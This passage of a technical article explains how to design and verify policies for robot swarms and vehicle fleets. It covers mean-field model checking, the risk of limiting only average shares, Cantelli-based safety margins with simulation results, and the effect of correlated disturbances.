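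Akshay and colleagues prove that policies that depend on the fleet's current distribution are always sufficient. But these policies require every robot to know how the whole fleet is distributed, and the search for them has no completeness guarantee. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) extends the certificates to requirements such as returning to a certain distribution infinitely often. Its proof rule is again sound and complete for distribution-dependent policies.

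### Designing the movement of a swarm

Swarm designers often start from a target distribution and choose a transition matrix M as the policy, so that x(t+1) = Mx(t) brings the fleet to that distribution and keeps every region below its limit on the way. Each robot then draws its moves from M and needs to know only its own position.

The difficulty is that robots can rarely move exactly as M prescribes. Demirer, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2016), in *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions*, give the example of balloons that drift with the wind. In the simplest version of their model, a balloon first measures where the wind would carry it and then accepts the move or stays where it is. If the wind would carry it from region j to region i with probability G(i, j), and it accepts with probability K(i, j), then it makes the move with probability

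M(i, j) = G(i, j) · K(i, j).

The weather determines G, so M is linear in the acceptance probabilities K. Demirer and colleagues can therefore find K by convex optimisation, with safety and convergence as hard constraints. A solver can reliably find the global optimum of a convex problem. If the balloon can also choose between several altitudes, the problem contains products of the probability of choosing an altitude and the probability of accepting the move, and is no longer convex. Treating each product as a single unknown restores convexity, much as expected visits replace action probabilities in the linear program for a constrained MDP.

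An engineer who also wants to maximise a reward over a fixed number of steps can use the earlier linear program for limits on every state at every step. The program stays the same, but the values that were one robot's probabilities are now shares of the fleet.

If the dispatcher wants to send all the couriers off as soon as possible, the best plan sends 10 per cent of the fleet at the first step and 8 per cent at each later one, to replace the couriers that have just left the detour. This keeps the average share on the detour at exactly 10 per cent until the final departures. The last couriers leave at step 13, when 29 per cent would still be waiting under a constant p = 0.09.

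### Checking with the mean-field limit

So far, no courier has affected another. When they do interact, the transition probabilities depend on the current distribution, and the matrix changes from step to step:

μ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s μ_t(s) · P_π(s, s′; μ_t)

As the number of agents N grows, the random shares of a fleet's agents in each state approach this deterministic path, called the mean-field limit, over any fixed number of steps. This holds if the agents follow the same rules, move independently given the current distribution, and have transition probabilities that change smoothly with that distribution. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

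This makes it possible to check one member of a large fleet. Luca Bortolussi and Jane Hillston introduced the idea for continuous time in 2012 under the name fluid model checking. Diego Latella, Michele Loreti and Mieke Massink developed a mean-field model checker for discrete time soon afterwards. The method has two steps:

1. Compute the deterministic path of the whole population.
2. Check a single agent on a Markov chain whose probabilities change over time according to that path.

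Suppose that crowding makes the detour more dangerous, so that a courier there crashes with probability 0.01 + 0.1d on each step, and its probability of arriving falls by the same amount. If the whole fleet leaves at once, d is 1, then 0.20, then 0.04, and so on. A courier's crash probability over the whole trip is then

0.11 + 0.20 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.014 + …

or about 0.117, more than twice the limit of 0.05. If each waiting courier leaves with probability 0.09 per step, d follows the values in the first table and the crash probability is about 0.020. The same policy on the road is safe or unsafe depending on how the fleet departs. The check needs four local states and a list of distributions, whereas the count model for 10,000 couriers has about 167 billion states.

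Unlike the rounded swarm model of Konur and colleagues, this calculation keeps fractions of an agent, so rare crashes do not round to zero. Like that model, though, it cannot give the probability of at least one crash in the fleet, because the mean-field path is a single sequence of averages. The path can also be misleading over long horizons, because a finite swarm with two stable patterns of behaviour will eventually switch between them by chance, while its mean-field path stays in one forever.

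### Why a limit on the average is too weak

If each of 100 independent agents crashes with probability 0.05, an average of 5 crash, so the mean-field path just meets a 5 per cent limit. But the probability that more than 5 crash is about 0.38. The couriers' fastest plan has the same problem. If each of 100 couriers decides independently when to leave, with probabilities that keep the average share on the detour at 10 per cent, the probability that more than 10 are on the detour at a given step is 0.42.

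When the average share is exactly on the limit, a larger fleet does not make exceeding the limit less likely. The actual share comes closer to its average, but in a large fleet it still exceeds the limit about half the time. For an average and a limit of 30 per cent, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.35 with 10 independent agents and 0.45 with 100, and it approaches 0.5 as the fleet grows. The probability is lower for the small fleet only because exactly 3 agents out of 10 is a common result and counts as within the limit.

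Fu and Dubey measured this effect in two tasks in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026). In the first, 10 to 100 agents start in one corner of a 6 by 6 grid and have to pass a wall with three openings. Each move goes wrong with probability 0.1. At any step, the probability that more than 30 per cent of the agents are in the same opening must be at most 0.40. The probability that at least 30 per cent are in the target cells at some time must be at least 0.90. In the second task, a fleet of electric cars has 12 steps to charge. There must be a probability of at least 0.90 that at least 80 per cent of the cars end with batteries at least 80 per cent full. To protect the transformer, the probability that more than half of the fleet charges fast at the same time must be at most 0.30.

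A linear program that limited only the averages pushed each average to its limit. It kept the average share of fast-charging cars at exactly one half at every step. Of the 500 simulated trials for each fleet size, up to 47 per cent broke the grid limit and 45 to 52 per cent broke the charging limit.

### Adding a margin

The remedy is to aim below the limit, by an amount that depends on how much the share varies. Cantelli's inequality gives a sufficient margin. If a random share has mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability that it exceeds m by x or more is at most

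σ² ÷ (σ² + x²).

Setting this equal to the permitted probability δ gives x = σ · √((1 − δ)/δ). The fleet therefore respects its limit β with probability at least 1 − δ if

m + σ · √((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ β.

For N independent agents, σ is √(m(1 − m)/N). The margin is σ multiplied by √((1 − δ)/δ), which is about 1.22 when δ = 0.40. The grid's limit is 30 per cent. With 100 agents, m = 0.247 gives σ = 0.043 and a margin of 0.053, so the engineer has to aim for 24.7 per cent. With 10,000 agents, the margin falls to about 0.006 and the target rises to 29.4 per cent.

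In Fu and Dubey's method, a policy can respond to the current distribution, for example by charging more slowly once most cars are nearly full. Each agent's action then depends on where the others are, so the agents are not independent, and the method tracks the variances and covariances of the shares as well as their means. At each step, the variation comes partly from existing deviations, which the policy may strengthen or dampen, and partly from the agents' new random moves, whose contribution is proportional to 1/N.

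The margin depends on the policy, which makes the problem non-linear. The algorithm starts from a policy such as the linear program's, approximates the effects of small changes to it with linear functions, and finds the best small change that satisfies the limits with their margins. It then recomputes the variances and repeats. For the grid, this took less than three minutes per fleet size on a laptop, including the simulated trials.

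The table shows results for the fleet sizes where the algorithm found a policy that met its own conditions. Each percentage is the highest over all steps and, for the grid, over all three openings.

| Task | Agents | Trials over the limit, averages only | Trials over the limit, with margin | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, at most 40% allowed | 20 | 39% | 12% | 4.4% |
| Grid | 50 | 44% | 8% | 1.5% |
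| Grid | 100 | 47% | 12% | 1.1% |
| Charging, at most 30% allowed | 50 | 49% | 6% | 8.0% |
| Charging | 100 | 52% | 8% | 5.8% |
| Charging | 200 | 51% | 7% | 4.1% |

The margin works, and it sacrifices less performance as the fleet grows. With 500 trials, each percentage has a sampling error of up to about four points, so the 44 per cent for 50 agents on the grid is not by itself clearly above the permitted 40. However, the calculation for independent agents gives 43 per cent, which supports the conclusion that the true figure is above 40.

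The policies with a margin are also much safer than they need to be. Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with the given mean and variance, even very skewed ones, whereas the share in a large fleet of independent agents has a distribution close to a bell curve. If 100 independent agents aim for 24.7 per cent, they exceed 30 per cent with probability about 0.09, well below Cantelli's bound of 0.40. With an exact binomial calculation, they could aim for about 29.4 per cent.

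This caution can make the conditions impossible to meet for small fleets. With 10 agents on the grid, the algorithm found no policy that satisfied them. Its best attempt still met both requirements in simulation, breaking the crowding limit in 40 per cent of trials, the most allowed.

Cantelli's inequality also becomes more conservative as the requirement becomes stricter. If the couriers may exceed 10 per cent on the detour with probability at most 0.05, the factor is 4.36 instead of 1.22, and 100 couriers would have to aim for an average of 2.8 per cent, whereas the binomial calculation gives about 6 per cent. An engineer whose agents are independent should use the binomial distribution, or the count model if it is small enough, and keep Cantelli's inequality for policies that react to the fleet.

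These limits apply to each step separately, so the risk of crowding accumulates over a run. Dividing the permitted probability of crowding among the steps limits the total risk, but it makes each step's margin wider.

### Interaction and shared shocks

Fu and Dubey assume that all agents follow the same known model and that other agents can influence only an agent's choice of action. The method therefore does not cover congestion that slows robots down or makes crashes more likely, as on the crowded detour. The variance calculation is approximate when the policy reacts to the distribution, so for a rigorous guarantee the engineer must add proven bounds on its error to the margin.

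The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the agents' random moves are independent once the current distribution is known. Fu and Dubey leave shared disturbances to future work. Ice, a power cut or a faulty software update can affect the whole fleet at once, and the variation then no longer disappears in a large fleet. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share is

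m(1 − m) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ρ = 0.1, the first term dominates for any large N. If the fleet may exceed the 30 per cent limit 40 per cent of the time, the engineer would have to aim for about 16 per cent, whether there are 10,000 agents or a million. In the extreme case, the whole fleet crashes together on one day in twenty, so each agent has a crash probability of 0.05. The average share of agents that crash is then 5 per cent for a fleet of any size, but on the bad day it is 100 per cent.

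If the engineer can identify the shared cause, the solution is a separate calculation for each kind of day, as for the couriers on the icy route. Otherwise the margin has to allow for the correlation. The operator has to estimate the correlation from records of the fleet working together, because it cannot be measured from data on single robots.
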